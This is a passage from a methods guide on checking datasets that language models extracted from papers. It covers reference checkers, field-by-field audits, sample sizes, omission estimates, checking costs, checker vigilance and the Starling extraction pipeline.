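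| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 181 | 1,509 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 167 | 4,028 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1, with database searches | 193 | 4,684 | 4% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 198 | 363 | 35% |

Claude Opus 4.7 flags nine out of ten faulty references, but it also wrongly flags about eight genuine ones for each faulty one it finds. GPT-5.1 raised more false alarms when it had access to databases, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

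The last checker first uses a program that compares each reference with the databases by fixed rules. This settled the clear cases, 882 of 1,119 references in the test. A model with search tools then examines the rest, and any reference that neither can settle counts as faulty. Kim and colleagues developed this program alongside the test, so it would probably do less well on other references.

The same checkers are much more useful on a list that a model wrote from memory. If 30% of the references are faulty, 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags are correct, instead of 11%. The checkers are less useful on recent papers, because an older model wasn't trained on them. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

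If a program deletes every entry it flags, each false alarm removes a correct entry, and nobody will notice. A dataset's builder can avoid this by keeping flagged entries in a separate list, with the name of the check each one failed, until someone has looked at them.

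## Checking entries by hand and with collaborators

After the automatic tests have run, someone has to resolve the entries they flagged and read some of those that passed, because mislabelled entries can pass every test. How people read an entry affects which errors they find.

### Opening the source before the entry

Where possible, the checker should read the source before looking at the model's value. For example, the agent's table lists ester E at 118 °C. A checker who has seen that number will search paper C for it, find it in the sentence about E, and may well tick the entry. A checker who searches for the compound instead will read the same sentence, write down 64 °C, and only then compare it with the model's value. In a spreadsheet, the checker can do this by hiding the column of model values.

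Two recent audits took this precaution. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, reviewed the datasets used to study security flaws in software. When they reread papers they had excluded, they hid the reason for the exclusion so that it couldn't sway the second reader. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, audited the UCR archive, a collection of 128 datasets for testing programs that classify time series such as heart traces. An AI agent reviewed each draft record and had to read every listed reference before opening the draft.

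With the source open, the checker can take the questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the object exist? The checker looks up the paper, and the compound, site or study that the entry names. The agent's entry from paper D fails here.
2. Is the value right? The checker reads the number and its unit from the page itself, since the converted text that the model received may have a garbled exponent.
3. Does the value belong to this object, under these conditions? This means reading the table's headers and the sentences around the number. This also rules out a melting point measured on a crude sample.
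4. Does the entry answer the question? The entry for anthracene is true but surplus.

When the model had the right papers, the third question deserves the most time, because the models in the calcium experiment copied the constants accurately but often got their context wrong.

None of these questions will reveal that benzoic acid is missing, because the table has no row for it. To find omissions, the checker has to go through paper B and ask which of its data should be in the table.

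The checker then logs the result for each field. The reviewing agent in the UCR audit had five possible findings for each important claim: confirmed with a quotation, quotation doesn't match, not found, contradicted, or omitted from the draft. For the chemist's table, a log on this pattern might begin like this:

| Entry | Field | Model's value | Checker's value | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene, paper A | Melting point | 80 °C | 80 °C | Confirmed |
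| Ester E, paper C | Melting point | 118 °C | 64 °C | Contradicted: 118 °C belongs to the acid |
| Naphthalene, paper D | Source | Paper D | None | Not found |
| Benzoic acid, paper B | Whole entry | None | 122 °C | Omitted |

The first line of the log is needed to work out an error rate later, because the changes alone don't show how many fields the checker looked at.

Swelam and colleagues also tagged every value with the kind of evidence behind it, such as a passage in the source, a calculation on the data files or the auditor's inference. If the sources didn't answer a question, the record had to include that fact and what was missing. They treated a fluent but unsupported account as a defect. The same rule is useful to human checkers, who can also be tempted to fill a gap with what they think they know.

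### An average that hides a broken column

The audit by Nong and colleagues shows why the log should cover each field separately. For each of 111 papers, the team filled in 13 fields, such as whether a dataset's flaws came from real software and how anyone had confirmed them. A language model drafted each record from the full paper and had to quote a passage for every graded value. The team then checked the records against the papers.

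In the first round they checked 68 records and changed at least one field in 31 of them (46%). They didn't log these changes by field, so the number of wrong values is unknown. The 68 records hold 884 values, 13 in each. The error rate could be anywhere from 3.5%, if each of the 31 records had one wrong value, to 46%, if every value in them was wrong. If the errors were scattered at random, it would be about 4.6%.

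The errors were probably not random, since Nong and colleagues describe two recurring faults. The model tended to accept a paper's own description of its data as "real-world" even though the team's definition was stricter, and it failed to apply a rule for papers that examine many datasets. In another record, the model had taken the dataset's size and labels from a sentence about someone else's dataset. The sentence was in the right paper, so a search for the quotation would have found it without revealing the error.

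A second extraction program produced another 31 records, separate from the 31 that changed in the first round. This time the authors kept count, and found 19 wrong values (5.1%) in 372 field checks, 12 per record. All 19 were in the field recording who wrote the code in the dataset. The program had entered "mixed" by default, but the papers pointed to human authors in 15 cases and to AI in 4.

| Field | Values checked | Wrong | Error rate |
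|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code | 31 | 19 | 61% |
| All other fields | 341 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 372 | 19 | 5.1% |

The average of 5.1% describes none of the fields. Someone who used these records to compare human code with AI code would be relying on a column that is mostly wrong, while someone who ignored that column would meet no known errors at all. (With no errors in 341 checks, the true rate in the other fields could still be as high as about 0.9%.)

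Errors spread evenly over a table require rechecking every entry, whereas a faulty default can be fixed by rechecking one column. Nong and colleagues corrected their faulty default throughout the dataset, including in records from the other program. A checker who finds the same mistake twice should therefore check the whole column before going on to the next row.

### One checker, two, or a specialist

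Cochrane's rules call for two independent extractors and an arbiter. Nong and colleagues used several arrangements in one project:

| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One author per record | All fields of 68 records | At least one change in 31 records |
| Three authors, separately | 33 flagged values in 31 other records | 1 value changed |
| Authors, field by field | 372 values in the same 31 records | 19 values changed |
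| One new reader per paper | 808 excluded papers | 217 restored |
| A second reader | 122 of the 591 papers still excluded | 7 restored |

The second and third lines concern the same records. The team first looked for signs of conflict, such as a value that contradicted its own quotation or an earlier coding of the paper. Three authors then judged each of the 33 flagged values separately and changed one. When authors later checked every field, they found the 19 wrong values that this procedure had left in place. Having three people judge flagged values helps little if the errors are elsewhere, so a builder with limited time should probably first have one person read every field of some records.

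The three authors agreed with each other 96% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because almost all their verdicts were to keep the existing value. Two people who each reject only 2 of 33 values would agree on about 89% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.47 for one pair of authors and 0.65 for each of the other two pairs, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The authors were also judging values that were already filled in, so, as Nong and colleagues point out, their agreement doesn't show that they would have chosen the same values from a blank form.

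For these flags, one author judging alone would have done nearly as well as three. Two of the three each rejected one value that the others kept, and the third never dissented. In the one case where all three rejected the model's value, they disagreed about its replacement. Two wanted to call the dataset synthetic, and one wanted to call it mined from real projects. They settled it using the written definition, which required "mined" material to come from real projects, whereas a model had generated this code. When checkers keep disagreeing about a field, the first step is to fix its definition.

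A second reading helped much more with the papers that the team had left out. Fixed rules, a language model and two of the authors had made the original selection from titles and abstracts. The three authors divided the 808 rejected papers among themselves, so that each paper got one fresh reading, and restored 217 (27%). A further reader then checked a sample of the rest. From the weighted sample, Nong and colleagues estimate that about 4.5% of the remaining papers still belonged in the review. One independent reading had therefore corrected most of the omissions, though the estimate is rough, with a range from 0.7% to 8.4%.

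Of the 217 missing papers, 155 dealt with programs that trigger a flaw, so the first selection had made this kind of research look rarer than it was. The reviewers also found partway through that their rule for including papers was too loose. They tightened it and reconsidered the affected papers, which is easier when the reason for each decision is recorded.

One careful checker may be enough for a plain fact that the paper states once, such as a sample size. A second checker, who hasn't seen the first one's answer, is worthwhile for a field that needs judgement or a result that will decide the conclusion. Two checkers can still make the same mistake, especially if both follow the same vague instruction or lack the same knowledge. A specialist is most useful for disputes that require knowledge of the subject, such as a disagreement over which of two measurement methods a paper from 1987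 used.

Swelam and colleagues used one agent to trace each UCR dataset to the study that produced it and draft a record, and another to review the draft. Two more agents, Claude Opus and GPT Astra, then worked out every verdict again from the records, and a further agent reconciled their answers. The researchers decided a verdict themselves only when the agents disagreed or the reconciling agent had low confidence. For contested datasets, they reread the sources.

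The UCR design puts people's time into the hard cases, but it relies on agents to recognise which cases are hard. The two agents that worked out the verdicts used the written records, not the original studies. If the draft misread a study and the reviewing agent missed the error, both verdict agents would start from the same false record and probably agree. Unanimous answers can be wrong, as in the organoid test. Anyone who copies the design should therefore also have a person read some of the verdicts on which every agent agreed.

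### Faults that no single row shows

The UCR audit also found faults that a checker could not see in any single row. One dataset, PigAirwayPressure, comes from an experiment on whether the pressure in a pig's airway can reveal internal bleeding before it becomes critical. The archive instead uses the recordings to test whether a program can identify which of 52 pigs produced each one. Even if a checker confirmed every recording and label, the dataset could not be used to measure how well a program detects bleeding. By the audit's count, the tasks in 52 of the 128 datasets are not real-world prediction problems.

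Other faults appear only when someone compares the rows. In PowerCons, a dataset of electricity use, 67 of the 180 series in the test set are identical to series in the training set, so a program that has memorized the training set can label them. In ElectricDevices, Swelam and colleagues found 54 groups of identical series with conflicting labels. Each label might look plausible on its own. A short program can find such duplicates if someone thinks to run it.

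Choosing the wrong objects to compare is harder to catch with a program. In the invented example of the whale strandings, the researcher also needs comparison sites, beaches where whales don't strand, to see whether the magnetic field is different there. Suppose the agent picks beaches on a coast where no pilot whales live. Someone checking the rows against their sources would pass every one, because this time the field values do come from NOAA's calculator, and the coordinates and the count of zero strandings are correct.

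A marine biologist would immediately reject these beaches as comparison sites. Whales never visit their coasts, so none could strand there, whatever the magnetic field is like. The researcher needs beaches that pilot whales swim past without stranding.

A coast that pilot whales seldom visit is hardly better. Long-finned pilot whales are rare in Dutch waters, and IFLScience reports only 17 strandings on the Dutch coast in over 400 years. That is about one every 24 years nationwide, so a single beach would almost certainly have none in a decade. A biologist might also question whether some of the strandings are good evidence about navigation. Two pilot whales that washed up in the Netherlands within a month of each other had choked on sole, so they would tell us little about navigation even though they would be correct entries in a list of strandings.

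A source can also be out of date. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some had been solved years earlier. Anyone who checked a table against the list before those entries were corrected would have confirmed the wrong status. Thomas Bloom, who curates the list, had worked on it carefully, but such errors are corrected only when somebody knows of or rediscovers an old paper.

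ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that language models ranked by importance, gives separately dated status notes for only 148 of its 500 entries. For the other 352, a reader can't easily tell when anyone last checked the status. This affects any measure of how fast problems are being solved, such as the one in djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), because an old solution can look like a new result if its status was updated late. Datasets with fields that can change over time also need to record when each of those fields was last checked.

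### The Hawaiʻi electricity report

Outdated values also caused trouble in a dispute about power plants in Hawaiʻi. In a report published on June 29, 2026, through the University of Hawaiʻi's economic research organization, the economist Michael Roberts and the doctoral student Ethan Hartley argued that Oʻahu doesn't need a new natural gas plant, because large solar farms would be cheaper.

Hawaiian Electric, the local utility, told Roberts that the report had mislabelled some of its contracts for solar farms with batteries. The report priced power from large solar farms at 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Civil Beat, a local news outlet, reported that this was the 2018 price and that the current price was 21 to 23 cents. The old prices were real, so a checker could have found them in a source, but the utility noticed the mistake because it knew its own contracts. AI may have had no part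 in this mistake, and Roberts blamed an assistant only for the next one.

Roberts quickly corrected the report, which had said that prices for solar power with storage on the US mainland were "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, when they had doubled. Roberts explained in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* that an AI assistant had wrongly summarised a Berkeley Lab study. "It looked right to me," Roberts said. The study exists, so looking up the reference would not have caught the error, but checking the prices in the study would have.

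Roberts then checked the whole report and found more mistakes. The report had presented projected mainland prices as actual ones and overstated the cost of the proposed gas project. On July 7, eight days after publication, Roberts withdrew it for revision.

Some of these errors had made the case against the gas project look stronger than it was. A critic who wants a different conclusion is more likely than the author to question a number that fits the argument. Hawaiian Electric was planning to upgrade one of its own power plants, so it had good reason to examine the solar prices. But like other interested critics, it had little reason to look for errors that helped it, and most of the other critics gave Roberts nothing specific to correct. Roberts found the remaining errors only by checking everything.

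Outside criticism also mixes errors in the data with disagreements about the argument. The Hawaiʻi State Energy Office's *Review of the Hartley/Roberts Report on Hawaiʻi’s Electricity Future* objects to how the report dealt with reliability and land use, among other things. Correcting the prices would not settle those objections. Roberts expects the conclusion about solar to still hold after the revision.

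In March 2026, the Hawaiʻi State Energy Office (2026) announced that it would remove a scenario from its study of fuels because an outside researcher, Dr. Fripp, had found an error in it. The office said that its published conclusions would not materially change, and its statement does not mention AI.

### Checking the correction

A correction is a new entry, often written in a hurry and under criticism. Roberts replaced an outdated price with a false trend. Retraction Watch described another faulty correction. A librarian looked up the references in a medical journal article and found that 12 of the 14 did not exist. When asked, the author supplied a replacement list that contained more nonexistent sources, and then a second one that was real.

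Topaz, who led the test of references from 26 models, is one of the few researchers who have publicly described finding a model's inventions in their own work. Topaz told Fortune (2026) that an AI tool had silently inserted a fabricated source into a paper, and that this was embarrassing for someone who studies hallucinations. Topaz and colleagues later examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 of them. That is only about one paper in 830, but no co-author, reviewer or editor had removed these references before publication.

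Co-authors often receive a finished manuscript, in which a false reference looks like any other. They can check more if they also receive the table, the supporting passages and the log, along with a specific request. A chemist could ask the laboratory that made ester E to confirm its melting point, and a marine biologist could review the choice of beaches before anyone collects data for them. If their answers lead to changes, someone other than the person who made each change should check it against the source again.

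## How many entries to check, and what checking costs

Reading every field of every entry can take almost as long as compiling the table by hand. Checking a random sample is much faster and gives a rough estimate of how many errors the table contains, but it fixes only the errors in the sample.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a checker draws 60 entries at random and finds them all correct. The table may still contain errors that the sample happened to miss. If a share p of all entries is wrong, the chance that n random entries are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and n at 60, this chance is 4.6%, so a clean sample would be a lucky draw if 5% of the table were wrong. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which the chance of a clean sample is exactly 5%. For more than about 30 entries, it is close to:

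- upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The bound is therefore about 5% for 60 clean entries and 1% for 300. If the checker finds errors in the sample, a larger number replaces the 3:

| Errors found | Number to divide by n | Bound for 60 entries | Bound for 300 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 10.5% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 13% | 2.6% |

The number of entries to check hardly depends on the size of the table, unless the sample is a large part of it. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), people audited 1,000 of 19,405 papers that an automated system had classified. For an error rate near 5%, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, and accounting for the total of 19,405 papers narrows that margin by less than 3% of its width.

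The bound holds only if the entries are chosen at random. The first 60 rows are not a random sample, because they may come from just a few papers, and neither are entries that the builder used to refine the prompt. The checker must also notice every error in the sample. If the checker notices only 80% of errors, the bound for 60 apparently clean entries rises to 3 ÷ (60 × 0.8), or about 6%.

A low error rate can still mean many errors, since 1% of 10,000 entries is 100. Showing that a table has no errors takes far more checking than showing that its error rate is low. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how much checking model-written documents need, assuming that half are faultless and the other half contain two false claims each. To be 80% sure that a document is faultless, a checker must check 5 claims without finding an error if the document has 10 claims,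 and 40 if it has 80. If the checker checks only 5 of 80 claims, a faulty document passes 88% of the time.

This is consistent with the rule of dividing 3 by n. When the number of false claims grew with the length of the document, a check of five claims remained almost as informative for long documents as for short ones. A fixed sample works well for measuring an error rate but poorly for finding one or two isolated errors. If a single entry could change the conclusion, as a very large trial can in a medical review, someone should check that entry whatever the sample shows.

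### Errors that come in clusters

Suppose a table has 1,000 entries, 20 from each of 50 papers, and the model misread one paper so badly that all 20 of its entries are wrong. The error rate is 2%. The checker's chance of missing the problem depends on how the entries are chosen:

| Entries checked | Papers to open | Chance of missing the bad paper |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 entries from each of three random papers | 3 | 94% |
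| 60 random entries from the whole table | About 36 | 29% |
| One random entry from every paper | 50 | 0% |

Checking many entries from a few papers saves time, because opening and understanding a paper takes most of the time. But entries from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together, so each further one adds less information. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the actual sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of entries checked per paper and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same paper. If ρ is 0.3, checking 60 entries from three papers, 20 from each, gives about as much information as checking nine independent entries.

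Model errors do cluster in this way. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a test on health economics papers, found that accuracy ranged from 58% for one paper to 88% for another. Across the papers, 9% of values for patient characteristics were wrong, compared with 25% for costs. The error rate for costs ranged from zero in some papers to 56% in others. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, a model averaged 92.0% accuracy over 23 fields but only 57.6% for the time between a COVID-19 infection and joining the study.

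Some fields also depend on others. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a plan for comparing people with Claude Sonnet 4.6, lists 70 fields, 26 of which depend on another. If the model picks the wrong main outcome for a trial, for example, the timing and result will be wrong too. The researchers plan to count only the first error in such a chain.

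A checker should therefore spread the sample over many papers and calculate an error rate for each field, which would expose a faulty column like the one in the software vulnerability audit. If the checker reads every field of 60 entries from different papers and finds no errors, the 5% bound applies to each field separately. Groups of entries that may have different error rates, such as those from scanned papers, need 60 error-free entries each for the same bound.

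*Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (Lu, 2026) examines 3,137 records of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Lu drew 500 records in proportion to the size of each family of materials and each temperature range, and had two models that had not built the database check them against the full papers. The first model accepted 93.4% of the records (95% interval, 90.9% to 95.3%). It accepted 90.6% of those on compounds already known to cause trouble and 94.5% of the rest.

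The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the judges. The second model accepted 91.8%, and the two models disagreed on 20 records. An error that both accepted would probably have gone unnoticed.

A proportional sample also contains few records from small groups. Some of Lu's records give a temperature that a paper predicted but nobody had measured. The database labels 5.9% of all records as predictions, but 41% of those at 250 K (−23 °C) or above. These predictions include four of the five records above 290 K. Anyone hoping for a room-temperature superconductor would look at those five records first, but a sample of one record in six will contain only about one of them. The labels are not fully reliable, since 15 of the 38 predicted values that the first model found in the sample were not labelled as predictions.

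The builder can check extra entries from a small group, but must then weight each group's error rate by its share of the table. Suppose scanned papers supply 10% of a table, and a checker finds 6 errors in 60 of their entries and 1 error in 60 of the other entries. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 5.8% (7 ÷ 120), but the right estimate for the table is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1.7%, or 2.5%.

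### Estimating what is missing

These samples all come from rows in the table, so they cannot reveal omissions. To estimate how many entries the model omitted, someone has to search the sources without seeing its table.

Suppose the model finds 80 correct entries, a person finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The model has found 40 of the person's 50, or 80%. If it has also found 80% of all the entries that exist, the total is about 100:

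- estimated total = model's entries × person's entries ÷ shared entries = 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

The two lists together contain 90 different entries, so about 10 are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With lists this short, the true total could be anywhere from 90 to about 110, even if chance is the only source of error.

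The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that the entries the person finds are no more likely than others to be on the model's list. This is often untrue, because an entry that is hard for a model to find may be hard for a person too. Suppose another 50 entries appear only in scanned tables that neither search covered. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 100 instead of 150. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

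A second model may be a poor choice for the independent search, because the three chatbots Liu and colleagues tested all missed the same quarter of the studies in the Cochrane reviews.

Errors in the lists can also make the estimate too high. If 8 of the model's 80 entries are invented, only 72 should go into the formula, and the estimate falls to 90. If the lists use different names for the same compound and nobody notices, the number of shared entries is too low, so the estimate is too high.

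It takes less work to pick some of the papers at random and list every entry the table should have from them. This measures what the model missed in those papers, but not the papers its search missed.

The person's list doesn't have to be complete, and it probably won't be. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes people labelling more than 10,000 short texts with facts about the speaker, such as being vegetarian. Their precision was above 90% for eight of the nine labels, but their recall was often around 50%. These figures come from texts that people and a model had labelled differently, so recall over the whole collection was probably better. In several cases the model found examples the people had missed.

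### The cost of checking everything

Checking every entry repairs errors as well as counting them. Let N be the number of entries, e the share that the model got wrong, and d the share of those errors that the checker catches. The times to compare are:

- with a model: setup time + N × checking time + N × e × d × repair time
- by hand: N × manual time

The residual error rate, the share of entries still wrong after checking, is e × (1 − d).

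Suppose a table has 1,000 entries, and each takes 6 minutes to compile by hand, 2 minutes to check and 6 minutes to repair. Setting up the model takes 10 hours, 5% of its entries are wrong, and the checker catches 80% of the errors. Checking every entry then takes about 33 hours, and repairing the 40 errors found takes 4 hours. With setup, the total is about 47 hours, compared with 100 by hand, and 10 entries are still wrong.

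The next table changes one assumption at a time. All of these figures are illustrative too.

| Change to the example | Hours with the model | Hours by hand | Entries still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 100 | 10 |
| The table has only 160 entries | 16 | 16 | About 2 |
| Checking takes 5.2 minutes | 101 | 100 | 10 |
| The model gets 40% of entries wrong | 75 | 100 | 80 |
| The checker catches only 40% of errors | 45 | 100 | 30 |
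| Two independent checkers read every entry | 81 | 100 | 2 |

The saving disappears if the table is small, because setup takes as long for 160 entries as for 1,000. It also disappears if checking takes nearly as long as compiling, which can happen when the checker has to read most of a paper to find out how its authors made a measurement.

The error rate has less effect on the time. In this example, the model would have to get about 71% of entries wrong before using it would take longer than working by hand. At that rate, 14% of entries would still be wrong after checking, so most researchers would reject the table at a much lower error rate. Careless checking also makes the method look faster, because a checker who finds fewer errors has fewer to repair, so the hours saved mean little without knowing how many errors remain.

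The formula also leaves out the time spent on false alarms, which are correct entries that a check flags as wrong. Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, used a program to search papers for the passages that models had quoted. The program failed to find 29 passages, but the team looked for each one by hand and found all but one in the papers. If false alarms affect 5% of the correct entries in the example and each takes 6 minutes to settle, they add almost 5 hours, which is more than the real repairs take.

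Surplus entries also take time. Romanov and colleagues found 2.7 of them per expected entry for GPT-5.5, and at that rate, spending half a minute on each would add more than 22 hours. Omissions can take about as long to fix. If the 1,000 entries are only 80% of those that exist, adding the other 250 by hand would take another 25 hours.

### Measured savings

The most extensive measurements come from Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. In six systematic reviews then in progress, they compared data extraction done entirely by people with extraction done by a version of Claude from 2023 or 2024 and verified by a person. The comparison covered 9,341 data elements, or cells, from 63 studies, and the people who judged the differences did not know which method had produced which answer.

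| Measure | Claude, verified by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Cells right | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Cells with major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Extracted values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Values found, of those that should be there | 89.4% | 86.5% |

Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. Omissions were the most common error with both methods. After a person verified Claude's work, nearly all the values in the finished table were reliable, but about one in ten of the values that should have been there was missing or wrong.

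The published 95% interval for the 91.0% runs from 90.4% to 91.6%, as the standard formula gives for 9,341 independent cells. But each study supplied about 148 cells, and errors within a study may be correlated. If that correlation were even 0.05, the cells would provide only as much information as about 1,100 independent ones, and the interval would be nearly three times as wide. The results are good evidence that the two methods were about equally accurate, but weaker evidence that Claude's help made the data better.

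Smaller studies report a wide range of time savings. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot in which two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trials, with a model's answers available half the time. With the model, the average time per item fell from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds, and accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, extracting data from each study took less than 14 minutes including human review, 22 minutes less than by hand.

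*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, the trial that Challener and O'Horo criticised for its easy fields, found that extraction took an average of 27.5 minutes with a model and 34.5 minutes without one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 minutes slower with the model to 17.3 minutes faster, so the model may not have saved any time.

A model can also help people find details they would otherwise overlook. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* reports that checking a model's values was faster than reading hospital records unaided, and at least as accurate. The accuracy gains were in less prominent fields, such as family history of cancer. One likely reason is that a person working alone has to scan many notes and may stop at the first plausible value.

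The largest savings come from studies that counted little or no checking. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, a model cut the work on 26 patients from 12–14 hours to less than one hour, but a person spent only a few seconds reviewing each case. The metabolic study that averaged 92.0% accuracy compared about 32 hours of manual work, with every article done twice, with three and a half hours for the model. The model cost about $4.50 to run, and the human work would cost roughly $520 at the minimum wage. But the model's figures cover only extraction, and someone would still have to find the wrong values.

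Judging by these measurements, taking 2 minutes to check an entry that would take 6 minutes to compile by hand is optimistic but possible. In the pilot with two researchers, working with the model took 73% as long as working without it. At that rate, the 1,000 entries in the example would take 83 hours, including setup. With the customised ChatGPT, the work took about 39% as long, which would bring the total to 49 hours.

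### Why checkers miss errors

The share of errors that a checker catches depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a value supposedly from an AI, and the worker had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers had deliberately made some of the values wrong.

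The workers caught 82% of values with wrong digits and about 77% of values from the wrong cell, such as the right type of emission for the wrong year. They caught only 31% of values that broke one of the task's rules, such as the requirement that emissions cover the whole company, although the rules were on every screen. A checker this good would miss about 12 of the 50 errors in the cost example if they were all values from the wrong cell, and about 35 if they all broke a rule. A specialist would probably do better, but the result suggests that checkers need training in how each field is defined as well as access to the source.

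Beck and colleagues also required some workers to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer values and missed more errors, but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Letting checkers mark a doubtful cell and leave the correction for later may therefore help. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no consistent difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong values.

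Four of the seven values that counted towards each worker's score were wrong. Errors are much rarer in a good table, and people are worse at noticing rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment on this effect, in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

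Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well, but needed more evidence before reporting one. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were not clearly better than novices at avoiding this. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead blame the misses on wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

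Nobody in these experiments was checking a dataset, so the size of the effect may be different for that task. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, which checkers seldom do. But if it carries over to dataset checking, a better model will reduce the final errors by less than the drop in its own error rate suggests. Suppose a new model cuts the share of wrong entries from 5% to 1%. If the checker still catches 80% of errors, the share left after checking falls from 1% to 0.2%. If the checker becomes less alert and catches only 60%, that share falls to 0.4%.

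People also tend to defer to a machine's suggestion, though *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which they relied on it less if they had to decide before seeing it. The *WhoSaidIt* team showed the model's labels only after people had chosen their own. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted all the data first, GPT-4 only checked it, and a person settled any disagreement. Having people go first protects their judgement but gives up most of the time a model could save, because they still do the whole extraction by hand. A compromise is to do this only for a random sample, where 60 entries at 6 minutes each take 6 hours.

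If 5% of entries are wrong, a sample of 60 will contain only about three errors, too few to show what share of errors a checker catches. The builder can measure that share by planting errors in the table and keeping a list of them. If a checker finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. The builder must then remove any planted errors the checker missed.

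Planted errors may also keep the checker alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in displays that rarely contained one. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, whether all or only half of these contained a T. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit depended on how often the researchers had planted each one. Planting misspelt names is therefore unlikely to help a checker notice a melting point that belongs to another compound, so the planted errors should include real values moved to the wrong row or column.

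The same test works for a model that checks entries. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers swapped columns and rows in a table of data from ten sources, which put wrong values in 40 cells. The model they tested flagged none of them and cited page numbers to support the wrong values.

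## How data compiled by people compares

Researchers who distrust a table built by a model usually turn to one compiled by people, assuming it has fewer errors. Jones and colleagues tested this assumption with Starling, the system they compared with five research agents. Starling turned biomedical papers into six datasets, and the team compared its entries with those in four widely used databases.

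### How Starling builds a dataset

Starling works from 22.5 million PubMed articles that the team could obtain as PDFs under licences that allow AI use. Software converted the text and tables but not the figures, so Starling misses any value that appears only in a graph. A language model then tagged each passage with the molecules, genes, diseases and other things it mentions, and the team linked the names to standard lists, so that "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" count as the same drug. The tags let the system skip papers that can't be relevant, because reading the whole collection for every request would cost too much.

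The user supplies one sentence, such as a request for all molecules with a reported ability to pass from the blood into the brain. Starling then works through five steps:

1. **Searching.** GPT-5.4 writes several searches, each with a filter and a description of the evidence it wants. For the brain task, one filter keeps passages that mention a small molecule and either "blood-brain barrier" or "cerebrospinal fluid". The description puts the most relevant passages first.
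2. **Testing the searches.** A second model estimates what share of the passages that pass the filters is relevant. It also reads 50 papers that fit the descriptions but that every filter excluded. GPT-5.4 revises the searches until at least 80% of the first group and at most 15% of the second are relevant, or until it reaches a limit on the number of searches.
3. **Fixing the fields.** The system extracts data from 100 papers without a set form. GPT-5.4 turns the results into one list of fields, such as whether a patient had eaten before taking a drug, and a rule for what counts as an entry. These then stay the same for the whole run.
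4. **Extracting.** Another model reads the selected passages and writes the entries, each with a PubMed number and a supporting passage.
5. **Judging.** A small model marks every entry on five points and drops any entry that fails one of them.

The five points are:

- The supporting passage is faithful to the paper.
- The entry falls within the task.
- The passage is really about the molecule, gene or other object that the entry names.
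- The main value is right.
- The rest of the entry agrees with the source.

The third point should catch mislabelled entries. The team had GPT-5.4 grade 30,000 entries, then trained the judge, a much smaller model called Qwen3.5-9B, to reproduce those grades.

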